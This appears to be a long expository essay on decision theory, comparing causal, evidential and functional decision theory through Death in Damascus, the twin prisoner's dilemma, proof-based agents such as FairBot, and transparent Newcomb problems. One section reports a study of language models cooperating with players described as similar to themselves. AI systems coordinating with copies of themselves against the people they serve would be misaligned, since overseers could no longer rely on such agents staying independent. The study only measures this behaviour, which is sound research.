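An FDT agent compares three possible outputs of her decision procedure. "Stay" is worth $0 and "flee" is worth −$1,000, because Death will be there in either case. "Buy the coin" is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499,499. Like an EDT agent, she therefore buys the coin if it is offered and stays otherwise.

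A CDT agent of the kind Joyce and Arntzenius describe turns the coin down. It would send her to each city half the time, so she values it at the average of what the two cities are worth to her, minus $1. An average is never higher than the larger of the two numbers. Whatever she believes about Death's plans, then, going straight to one of the cities looks at least $1 better than buying the coin. At equilibrium the cities look worth $499,500 each and the coin $499,499. (Yudkowsky and Soares put the value of a toss at $500,500, apparently counting staying as a gain of $1,000 instead of fleeing as a loss.)

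She expects to die without the coin, because she knows that Death is a perfect predictor. But when she calculates what each act is worth, she treats her location and Death's as unrelated, so she chooses as if she had at least a 50% chance of living. Yudkowsky and Soares think this mismatch between what she believes and what she imagines when choosing is the underlying fault in CDT.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed published a closely related argument in 2014, and Levinstein and Soares make it central to their case against CDT. In their version, the journey to Aleppo is free. Life is worth $1,000, so one of the cities always looks worth at least $500, while the coin looks worth only $499. They find it hard to believe that even a committed causal theorist would refuse to buy it.

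### The causal theorist's replies

Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, denies that instability is a fault in CDT. At each moment, CDT recommends the act that looks best given the agent's current beliefs. If her beliefs change because she notices what she is inclined to do, the recommendation should change too. Armendt does not require her to reach equilibrium before acting, because thinking takes time and may not be worth it. If she foresees that further thought would end in a tie, she can just pick a city. She may well regret her choice afterwards, but in this problem she would regret either one, so he does not count foreseeable regret against an act. Fusco (2023) also appeals to how an agent's choice bears on her beliefs, in defending CDT against an argument by Adam Elga in which the laws of nature play the part of the predictor.

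This is a reasonable account of why a CDT agent keeps changing her mind, but it gives her no reason to buy the coin, because one of the cities looks better than the coin at every stage of her deliberation.

The strongest causal reply on that point is Schwarz's *Dicing with death* (2017), a blog post that answers Ahmed and predates the journal version of Levinstein and Soares's paper. When a CDT agent is stuck between two cities, something other than reasoning has to break the tie, and it will seem like chance to her. Ahmed assumes that Death can predict this tie-breaker but not the coin. If Death could not predict the tie-breaker, an undecided CDT agent would survive half the time without paying anything. An EDT agent would do worse, because she would pay for the coin if it was unpredictable and might walk to Aleppo and die if it was predictable.

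In the remaining case, the one Ahmed had in mind, Schwarz argues that CDT does not recommend indecision. If the agent stays undecided, a tie-breaker that Death has foreseen will settle the matter and she is certain to die, so any definite choice looks better to her. But no definite choice is stable either. If she is sure that she will toss the coin, she has no idea which city Death has picked, and going straight to Aleppo would give her the same chance of survival without the fee. CDT therefore permits none of her options.

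Schwarz admits that this is "a little awkward", but finds it less absurd than it sounds. Suppose the agent had to give up her arms for the coin. An EDT agent would still take it if she valued her life enough. But an agent about to toss it could reflect that she might walk to Aleppo instead, with the same chance of survival and both arms. Perhaps people feel that tossing must be rational only because the other two choices clearly aren't, and they assume that one of the three has to be.

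An FDT agent would answer that Death would also have foreseen the walk to Aleppo. The coin is worth a great deal to anyone who accepts that answer. Schwarz also suggests that CDT might need an extra rule for problems with no stable choice. One such rule would rank the agent's possible states of mind by how well she can expect to do in each, and would favour tossing the coin. Levinstein and Soares concede in a note that some other version of CDT might recommend buying. The coin argument therefore counts against the versions of CDT that Joyce and Arntzenius defend, but a causal theorist can escape it by adding to the theory.

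### When the best act is dominated

Levinstein and Soares constructed another case, Death on Olympus, to catch every standard version of CDT. The agent can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo, both for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000. If she dies on Olympus, however, she gets to talk to the gods afterwards, which is worth $1,501. Her payoffs in dollars are:

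| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is, climbing Olympus is worse than either going to Aleppo or staying in Damascus. A CDT agent will not choose a dominated act, so she chooses one of the two cities, meets Death and gets nothing. An FDT agent supposes that Death will be wherever her procedure sends her, so she climbs Olympus and gets $500. Changing how a CDT agent deliberates or breaks ties makes no difference. The only exception Levinstein and Soares know of is an unusual theory of Wolfgang Spohn's, which counts as a form of CDT but also recommends one-boxing.

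The case adds less to Newcomb's problem than it seems to, because one-boxing is also dominated. A causal theorist who two-boxes for that reason can refuse to climb Olympus for the same reason. The new difficulty is that the CDT agent has no comfortable alternative. Two-boxers are at least content with their choice, whereas someone who rejects Olympus must go to a city she will wish she had avoided.

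### Cases that are awkward for FDT

An EDT agent would also stay in Damascus, buy the coin and climb Olympus, so none of these cases is a reason to prefer FDT to EDT. Levinstein and Soares say that only FDT gets the right answers for the right reason, and they use other problems to show where EDT goes wrong. They also discuss two of the philosopher Andy Egan's unstable cases against CDT, and FDT has its own problems with both.

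In Murder Lesion, the agent is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and not shooting 0. Twenty percent of people have a brain lesion that steadies their nerves but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. So 16% of the population shoot and miss while 8% shoot and hit, and shooters average about −17.

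A CDT agent who ignores what her choice indicates gives herself a 20% chance of having the lesion and values shooting at 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. As she becomes more inclined to shoot, she thinks the lesion more likely, and she reaches equilibrium when its probability is 25% and shooting is worth 0. Levinstein and Soares consider a variant in which nearly all shooters have the lesion and nearly all others lack it. They calculate that CDT agents would shoot about a quarter of the time and average −7.5. They say it seems irrational to do predictably worse than people who never shoot.

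FDT's recommendation is not obvious, because the lesion cannot change the output of a mathematical function and so must affect people's acts in some other way. Levinstein and Soares suppose that some people are wired to shoot or to abstain automatically, in proportions that depend on the lesion, and that the rest do what FDT recommends. Among the rest, the chance of having the lesion is still 20%, so shooting is worth 2 and FDT recommends it.

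They concede that agents who shoot may do worse on average than agents who do not, and reply that the difference comes from factors outside FDT's control. This reply is fair, but causal theorists give much the same one to "Why ain'cha rich?" It also weakens the complaint about CDT agents who sometimes shoot, since FDT recommends shooting every time in their version of the story.

In Egan's other case, pressing a button would kill all psychopaths. The agent would like to be rid of them but would much rather not die, and she is confident that only a psychopath would press it. A CDT agent following Joyce's method is very likely to refrain, though she may press with some small probability. Levinstein and Soares think psychopathy is largely a matter of what one would decide in various circumstances. If so, whether the agent is a psychopath depends on the output of her decision procedure, and FDT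 recommends not pressing. But they acknowledge that psychopathy could also be modeled like the lesion, as a condition that bypasses a person's reasoning. FDT might then recommend pressing if psychopaths were rare enough.

In both cases the recommendation depends on what one assumes varies with the output of the agent's procedure. Levinstein and Soares admit that they too lack a general theory of these dependencies, including an account of when two procedures are similar enough for their outputs to vary together. They argue that the right dependencies are clear enough in the problems they discuss. That is plausible for Death, whose perfect predictions must match whatever the agent decides, but much less plausible for the lesion.

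## The prisoner's dilemma with a twin: when two processes make the same decision

The dependencies that FDT relies on should be clearest when two agents think in exactly the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares open their paper with such a case, a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her perfect psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and know that they reason alike. The agent's winnings depend on both choices:

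| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box. David Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

A CDT agent defects for the same reason that she two-boxes: defecting gets her $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates because her cooperating would be a sure sign that her twin will too. An FDT agent also cooperates, but she does so because she thinks of herself and her twin as carrying out the same reasoning, and asks what it should conclude. She gets $1,000,000 if it concludes "cooperate" and $1,000 if it concludes "defect".

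This argument is older than FDT. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces it to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. One later version compares the players to two good students who are bound to get the same answer to the same sum. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning "superrationality".

Game theorists usually reject the argument and recommend defecting in any prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. Soares discusses this with an anonymous correspondent in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Game theorists often assume that the players are rational and that everybody knows it. Soares thinks that in practice this means assuming that everybody follows CDT. If the players instead knew that they all followed FDT, they would cooperate.

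Schwarz holds that the agent should defect. He grants in *On Functional Decision Theory* that twins who cooperate do better, but he points out that making twins care about each other would also get them to cooperate. In his version with prison sentences, this could mean that each prisoner minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, the two serve a total of two years if she stays silent too and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence now dominates, so even a CDT agent stays silent. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have solved such problems this way. That would explain why people often cooperate, but it leaves open what two entirely selfish twins should do.

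### Supposing that one's procedure gave another output

If an FDT agent's decision procedure outputs "cooperate" when she faces her twin, that output is a necessary mathematical fact, like 6288 + 1048 = 7336. To consider defecting, she has to suppose that this fact is false. Such a supposition is called a logical counterfactual, and FDT needs an account of what else would be different if it held. For a perfect twin, it seems obvious that the twin would defect too. Yudkowsky and Soares would like a general operation that takes any mathematical sentence and revises the agent's beliefs as if the sentence were true, but they do not know how to define one.

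Schwarz asks why the agent can't suppose something possible instead, such as "I am the kind of agent who defects here". Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines making her decision with a different function. They reply that this gains nothing. If she imagines that only she has changed, her twin will no longer match her. To keep the match, she must imagine that everyone who runs or predicts her actual function also behaves as though that function had changed, so she again needs to know who they are.

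One of Schwarz's three worries about suppositions of this kind comes from how mathematicians reason in proofs by contradiction. They suppose something impossible, such as that there is a largest prime number, and accept everything that follows, however absurd. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so if an FDT agent reasoned this way, she would conclude that if her procedure output "defect", her twin would both defect and cooperate.

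His second worry is that the agent violates the laws of probability when she supposes that her procedure outputs "defect". She presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that the procedure outputs "cooperate". The laws of probability forbid her from being certain of some premises but not of a conclusion that follows from them.

This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares say that James Joyce's representation theorem applies to FDT. The theorem shows that anyone whose preferences and beliefs satisfy certain axioms will choose as though maximising expected utility. It leaves open what an agent should suppose when she considers an act, and Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as one way to specify this. Schwarz replies that Joyce's axioms require the agent's probabilities to remain coherent under the supposition. The axioms also require that when she supposes an act, she supposes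 that she performs it. FDT can violate this too, since an FDT agent may favour refusing blackmail on the basis of situations in which nobody blackmails her and she has nothing to refuse.

The third worry is that supposing a change in one of FDT's recommendations might change others too. Suppose FDT recommends one act in the twin dilemma and another in an unrelated problem. If the agent can't suppose that the first recommendation is different while holding the second fixed, she may choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

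In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill doubts that anyone can imagine the right sort of mathematical change. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so a world in which 6288 and 1048 did not add up to 7336 might not even have atoms. An agent choosing between cooperation and defection does not want to compare the actual world with that one.

### Whether two processes run the same algorithm

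Even if these suppositions made sense, the agent would still have to know which other processes run her procedure. MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours, except that it displays a minus sign exactly when ours would not. Which calculation it performs depends on what the sign means in that country, and not on anything inside the calculator. If the sign means the same there as it does here, the calculator works out each sum and then gives the negative of the answer. If people there write a minus sign in front of positive numbers instead of negative ones, it does exactly what ours does.

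On most accounts of physical computation, a process can run many algorithms at once, depending on how we map its states onto steps of a computation. MacAskill suggests that some part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision procedure under one such mapping. The agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice, and the effects of that change could easily outweigh what she stood to win from her twin.

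The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, asks about people who are similar to the agent but not copies of her, such as her brother. Their decision procedures are different functions from hers. Her function could not have given a different output, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is no answer to whether theirs would have done so if hers had. The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem, because a predictor will rarely run exactly the agent's procedure.

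Bentham's Bulldog argues that an obvious solution, using ordinary conditional probabilities, turns FDT into an updateless form of EDT. The agent would ask how likely her brother is to cooperate, given that her own procedure outputs "cooperate". Suppose a predictor looks only at whether the agent has a gene that is common among two-boxers. Learning that her procedure outputs "one-box" would make her think she probably lacks the gene, so under this version of FDT she should one-box. For similar reasons, she should refrain from smoking in the smoking lesion problem. FDT was supposed to recommend two-boxing in the first case and smoking in the second.

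She might try counting only her correlations with other algorithms, since a lesion is not an algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog then changes the example so that the lesion itself is harmless, but an algorithm checks whether she has it and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her output is now correlated with that of an algorithm, so she again refrains from smoking.

This argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants FDT both to cooperate with near-copies and to smoke. It is less of a problem for supporters of UDT who are content with an updateless form of EDT, especially if they accept the tickle defence. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some supporters of FDT hope to define an evidential version, in which the agent conditions on the output of her procedure. They say nobody has yet formally defined probabilities conditional on a false mathematical statement.

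Bentham's Bulldog also describes a paradox. An agent faces someone who has been psychologically identical to her up to the moment of the dilemma, and he defects. Since he defects, she should defect too. But then they are running the same algorithm, so she should cooperate. If she cooperates, though, they are not running the same algorithm, so she should defect. A functional decision theorist can answer that if the two compute the same function in the same circumstances, the agent cannot hold his choice fixed while varying her own. That seems right, but it assumes that something other than their choices determines whether they compute the same function, which MacAskill denies.

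### Technical difficulties and practical tests

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. An FDT agent only has to work out how other people's choices and predictions would differ if her procedure had another output, which is a much narrower task than reasoning about impossibilities in general. People are already fairly good at noticing when somebody is predicting them.

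The analogy with conjectures is imperfect. A mathematician who does not know whether a conjecture is true is considering something that may well be true, but an agent who considers defecting after working out that she will cooperate is considering something she knows she will not do.

The graph that Yudkowsky and Soares require as an input avoids Schwarz's first worry, because the agent only follows the graph's arrows and doesn't derive everything that follows from the change. If the graph has an arrow from her procedure to her twin's choice and none to the rest of arithmetic, only the twin's choice changes. But the graph then already contains all the answers the critics were asking for.

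Some supporters reply that causal theorists are no better off. Commenters on LessWrong who answered Bentham's Bulldog pointed out that it is also unclear what makes a causal graph correct. Soares adds that any deterministic agent has to imagine impossibilities when it deliberates, since it considers several acts but can perform only one. Schwarz denies that CDT requires this, because a causal theorist who imagines one-boxing is imagining an ordinary possible world in which her decision procedure recommends it. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that researchers have good methods for discovering causes but not for discovering logical dependencies.

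One of the commenters offers a test for sameness that does not depend on what a calculator's symbols mean. Two processes are relevantly alike if knowing the output of one helps to work out the output of the other. Suppose the agent is a computer program in a red room, and its twin is the same program translated into another programming language and running in a blue room. The agent assumes that it cooperates and looks at the steps by which it would have reached that conclusion. The steps are still valid if it swaps "red" and "blue" throughout, so the same program would cooperate in a blue room. The agent can also prove that the translation never affects behaviour, so it concludes that if it cooperates, its twin will too. The foreign calculator also passes this test, because changing the sign turns one display into the other.

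*Pragmatic FDT*, proposed in July 2026, turns this idea into a procedure. The agent first works out what CDT recommends and how much she can expect from it. She then looks for processes that seem to match her own decision process, perhaps after relabelling inputs and outputs. For each match, she works out what she would gain by choosing as if she controlled both processes, allowing for the chance that the match is not real. If no match offers an improvement, she follows CDT.

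In the twin dilemma, CDT recommends defecting, which gets an agent $1,000 if her twin defects too. Suppose she thinks there is a probability *r* that her twin's reasoning matches hers, and that otherwise the twin will defect. Cooperating is then worth *r* × $1,000,000 on average, compared with $1,000 for defecting, so she should cooperate if *r* is above 0.1%. She need not consider whether her reasoning also matches something in the US economy, because she has no way to find such a match or use it to her advantage.

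The agent can look for matches by ordinary means, such as comparing source code or checking whether two programs give the same outputs on many inputs. This approach makes FDT easier to apply and gives a sensible answer to the puzzle about the calculators. But it assumes that the agent should choose as if she controlled the matching process, which causal theorists dispute. Its recommendations also depend on which matches an agent can find, so two agents in the same situation could rightly choose differently.

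### Agents that search for proofs

Another approach is to replace suppositions with proofs. Suppose a program has its own source code and a complete description of its situation. For each act, it searches for a proof that "if I do this, I get that much", and it then performs the act with the best proven result. A program facing an exact copy could prove that both give the same output, and therefore that if it cooperates, it gets $1,000,000, without considering what the world would be like if arithmetic were different.

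Such a program can go wrong in very simple situations. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. So if the agent is going to take the $5, "if I take the $10, I get nothing" and "if I take the $10, I get a million dollars" are both true. The agent may prove the first statement and take the $5 because of it.

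Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, shows how this can happen. It applies to any formal system that includes basic arithmetic. Suppose such a system can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof. Then the system can also prove the statement itself. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* applies the theorem to an agent that acts on any valid proof that some act is best. Let X be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it does not, it gets no more than $5", and suppose the agent searches for a proof of X.

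1. If X has a proof, the search finds it and the agent takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is also true, because the agent did not do otherwise.
3. So if X has a proof, X is true. The agent's formal system can follow this reasoning and prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, X has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

What the agent proved is true, but the proof is spurious, meaning that it doesn't show what the agent would have got by taking the $10.

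A well-designed search can avoid this problem, but a poor one might run into it by accident. If the agent needed a long calculation to see that the other bill was worth $10, this would lengthen the genuine proof but not the spurious one. An agent that tried the shortest proofs first might then take the $5.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes one remedy, which is to make the agent act against any proof about what it will do. If it finds a proof that it will take the $5, it takes the $10. Such a proof can then exist only if the formal system proves falsehoods, so otherwise the agent can't be led to the worse choice through such a proof.

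The same problem arises for agents that assign probabilities to mathematical statements instead of proving them. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* discusses agents that keep mistaken beliefs about an act because they never perform it. Occasionally choosing at random would let them learn from the results, but this might not help in the twin dilemma. If the agent experimented with defecting while its twin cooperated, it would get $1,001,000 and wrongly conclude that defecting is better.

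### How FairBot cooperates with itself

Löb's theorem is more helpful when two programs can read each other's source code before they play. The simplest program that cooperates safely in this setting is CliqueBot, which cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy stops the two from cooperating. If two programs instead simulated each other, each simulation would have to contain another, and neither program would finish.

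Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. As long as these axioms prove nothing false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so nobody can exploit it.

It is not obvious what FairBot does against another FairBot. Each is waiting for a proof that the other will cooperate, so it seems that they could equally well both cooperate or both defect. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to show that they cooperate. Call the two programs F and G:

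1. If there is a proof that F cooperates, G finds it and cooperates. If there is a proof that G cooperates, F finds it and cooperates.
2. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both do cooperate.
3. Peano arithmetic can prove step 2. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that both cooperate.
4. Each program finds this proof and cooperates.

The two programs cooperate rather than defect because each looks for a proof of cooperation and defects only if it finds none. The argument does not require the programs to share code or even a programming language. A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs, but a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length gives the same result if the limit is high enough.

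FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste, since FairBot would get more by defecting. They designed PrudentBot, which, before cooperating, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. This second proof needs an extra axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot, for example, defects against DefectBot because it can't find a proof that DefectBot will cooperate, and without the axiom PrudentBot could not prove that no such proof exists.

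| | Exact copy | Copy with rewritten code | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| PrudentBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |

These results answer part of the objection about near-copies. FairBot only needs a proof of what its opponent will do, not information about whether the opponent runs the same algorithm or how it would behave if mathematics were different. FairBot and PrudentBot, for example, cooperate with each other even though they are different algorithms.

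However, FairBot follows a rule it was given rather than working out from the payoffs that it should cooperate. The rule works well in the prisoner's dilemma. A causal theorist could choose PrudentBot to play for her, because her opponent will read its code and so her choice of program will affect what the opponent does. Barasz and colleagues also found several obstacles to saying which program of this kind is best. In other bargaining games, programs with different conditions for cooperating may fail to agree. The proofs also don't help two human twins in separate rooms, because people cannot read each other's source code.

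### Language models and similarity scores

AI systems are often copies or near-copies of one another, and they may have this information without being able to prove anything about each other's behaviour. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested how nine language models respond to such information. They told each model to maximise its own points in a single prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earned each player 2 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 3 and a lone cooperator got 0.

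The researchers also told the model how similarly it and the other player reason about the same strategic problem, using scores from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They added in the prompt that the other player had the same information and was independently trying to maximise its own points. They collected ten responses for each decision.

When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The scores changed this for most of them:

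| Models | Response to the similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | always defected at 0%, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cooperated most at 80%, in 70% of responses, and fell back to none at higher scores |
| GPT 5.4 mini | defected at every score |
| GPT-4o | chose unpredictably at every score, and cooperated slightly more as the score rose |

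If a model treats the score *s* as the chance that the other player will switch to cooperating along with it, and expects the other player to defect otherwise, then cooperating is worth 2*s* points and defecting is worth 1. The model should therefore cooperate when *s* is above 50%. In one test, Gemini switched sharply from defecting to cooperating around this point when the researchers let it reason longer.

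The models' written reasoning suggests that they were mostly pursuing their own points, and they rarely appealed to the good of both players. As the scores rose, the models more often argued, as Hofstadter did, that similar reasoners will reach the same conclusion. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason like a causal theorist, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it could not influence, and it defected even at 100%.

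The experiment measures how models behave, and Kundu and colleagues say it is unlikely to settle how an ideally rational agent should choose. A causal theorist who regards the similarity as mere correlation will defect at any score. The results also can't be used to choose between EDT and FDT, since both recommend cooperating with a player who reasons in the same way.

Some of the cooperation would be hard to justify on any of these theories. In a further test, the researchers told the models what the similarity score was based on, which was sometimes only random coin tosses or die rolls. Such a score is no evidence of how the other player will choose. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the score as meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%.

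## Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes: keeping to a choice after the benefit has arrived

In Newcomb's problem, the agent does not know when she chooses whether box B is full. Seeing the million may seem to change what she should choose. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a related case in which someone must decide whether to pay for a benefit after receiving it.

In Parfit's example, a man's car breaks down in the desert. He offers a stranger a large reward for driving him home, but he can't pay until they arrive. He is unable to lie convincingly, and he never does anything that he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows that he will not pay. The stranger can tell, and leaves him there for the night. Deciding to keep his promise would get him home, but Parfit argues that he can't make that decision, because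 nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a version with higher stakes, in which the hitchhiker is dying and rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her. A driver will take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99% accuracy. The question is whether she should pay once she has reached the city.

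They compare this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 in box A on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both are full and must decide whether to leave the $1,000.

The two problems match at each point (counting death as $0):

| | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
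| Who predicts | the driver, 99% accurate | the predictor, 99% accurate |
| What they predict | whether she would pay on reaching the city | whether she would leave box A on seeing both boxes full |
| What she knows when she chooses | she is in the city | box B is full |
| She gives up the $1,000 | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| She keeps the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| The prediction went against her | she dies: $0 | box B is empty, and she takes box A: $1,000 |

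Every outcome with the boxes is worth $1,000 more than its counterpart in the desert, which makes no difference to how the choices compare.

### Why CDT and EDT agents keep the $1,000

A CDT agent who sees that both boxes are full takes both, because nothing she does now can empty box B, and she gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. An EDT agent also takes both. If box B were opaque, leaving the $1,000 would be evidence that box B was full, but she can already see that it is. Both agents refuse to pay the driver for the same reasons.

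If they understand themselves, they know this in advance and cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver nearly always leaves them to die. In the transparent-box problem, they usually find box B empty and average $11,000, the same as two-boxers in the original problem.

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) explains that Gibbard and Harper used a case with transparent boxes to defend CDT. Evidential theorists had pointed out that one-boxers get rich, but with transparent boxes their own theory leaves them poor too. Gibbard and Harper concluded that getting rich in such cases doesn't show that a choice was rational. *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (Lewis 1981) similarly held that two-boxers never have a choice between taking the million and leaving it, which is easy to believe when they can see that the box is empty.

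Yudkowsky and Soares conclude the opposite, that both standard theories are wrong. They acknowledge that most people would take both transparent boxes, but many of the same people think the hitchhiker should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that these intuitions differ because the money in the box is vivid in one story and death in the desert in the other, and because cheating a rescuer seems immoral. They put little trust in intuitions that change with the wording.

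The moral explanation weakens the hitchhiker as evidence for FDT. If breaking her word would trouble the hitchhiker more than losing $1,000, even a CDT agent would pay, and the driver would believe her. The transparent boxes are a cleaner test because taking both cheats nobody, and intuition mostly favours doing so. MacAskill, for example, thinks that an agent who is certain of each act's outcome must choose the act with the better one.

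### How an FDT agent treats what she sees

An FDT agent leaves the $1,000 even though she can see the million. Her graph has two variables for the output of her decision procedure, one for when box B is full and one for when it is empty. When she sees that the box is full, she uses the observation only to determine which variable she is now choosing. She does not set the probability of a full box to 1, as a CDT or EDT agent would.

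Let *q* be the probability that she would take both boxes if she found box B empty. She compares two outputs for the case in which she finds it full:

- "Take only B": 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10*q*
- "Take both": 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990*q*

In the first line, the predictor is right 99% of the time and fills the box. She finds it empty the other 1% of the time, and her payoff then depends on *q*. In the second line, the box is full only if the predictor makes a mistake. (The paper misprints the $10,010.) She has no reason to leave the $1,000 beside an empty box, so *q* should be 1, and the totals are $990,010 and $11,000. By the same calculation, the hitchhiker should pay, again with an advantage of $979,010, and this would hold even if the driver were much worse at spotting lies.

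When this agent imagines taking both boxes, she imagines that one of them is probably empty, even though she can see that it is full. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this in the same way they defend one-boxing when the box is opaque. They argue that if her reasoning led her to take both, she would probably never have seen the million.

The predictor has to forecast what she would do *on seeing a full box*, not simply what she will do. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) show why in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. Suppose the predictor instead fills box B if it expects her to one-box, and her policy is to one-box only when box B is empty. If it fills the box, she takes both, and if it leaves the box empty, she takes one. The prediction is wrong either way, so nobody could reliably predict such an agent. Gibbard and Harper's version excludes people with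 such policies, but forecasting her response to a full box avoids the problem without excluding anyone.

### Updatelessness and six decision theories

MacDermott and colleagues define an updateless theory as one that evaluates policies without conditioning on what the agent has observed. Both parts of the definition are necessary. If an agent chose among policies but still conditioned on seeing a full box, she would consider only situations in which the box is full, and the policy of taking both boxes would earn $1,000 more.

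An updateless agent still uses her observations. Her policy can be to leave the $1,000 when box B is full and take it when box B is empty, so she has to look at the box to follow it. But she judges the policy by the probabilities she had before she looked.

This is one of two ways in which MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories. The other is whether the agent works out what would follow from a choice by the method of EDT, CDT or FDT. Combining these three methods with the updateful and updateless approaches gives six theories:

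| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| CDT | two-box | two-box | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one-box | one-box | defect |
| FDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT evaluates policies by their physical effects. The predictor examines the agent and works out how she is disposed to act, so her policy can physically cause the prediction. The theory therefore favours one-boxing, whether or not the box is transparent. But her policy has no physical effect on her twin's policy, even if both come from the same source code, so she defects in the twin dilemma.

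With transparent boxes, all three updateless theories recommend one-boxing and all three updateful theories recommend two-boxing, however they work out consequences. Updatelessness, not logical dependence, therefore explains why an FDT agent leaves the $1,000. Someone who thinks logical counterfactuals make no sense can still one-box here by adopting updateless CDT or updateless EDT. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably a good enough substitute for FDT. It needs only ordinary correlations, and its advice seems to differ from FDT's only in questionable problems such as the smoking lesion.

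The lesson holds only when the policy influences the prediction. Meacham imagines a predictor who decides what to put in an opaque box before the agent is born. A CDT agent would take both boxes even if she could bind herself, and an updateless CDT agent presumably would too, because neither could affect the prediction. An FDT agent would one-box if the predictor had somehow worked out the output of her decision procedure, so logical dependence matters here.

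### The argument from precommitment

CDT and EDT agents who knew they would face the transparent boxes, and could bind themselves before the prediction, would commit to leaving the $1,000 beside a full box. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that this commitment would raise their expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent should act as she would have bound herself to act, even if she had no chance to bind herself.

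Defenders of the standard theories can instead blame the agent's lack of a chance to bind herself. Meacham discusses a case without a predictor, from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, over two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Accepting any single piece cannot make the difference between a finite number and an infinite one, so she accepts each piece and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself, she would stop after some finite number. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that nothing is wrong with her decision theory, and that rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations.

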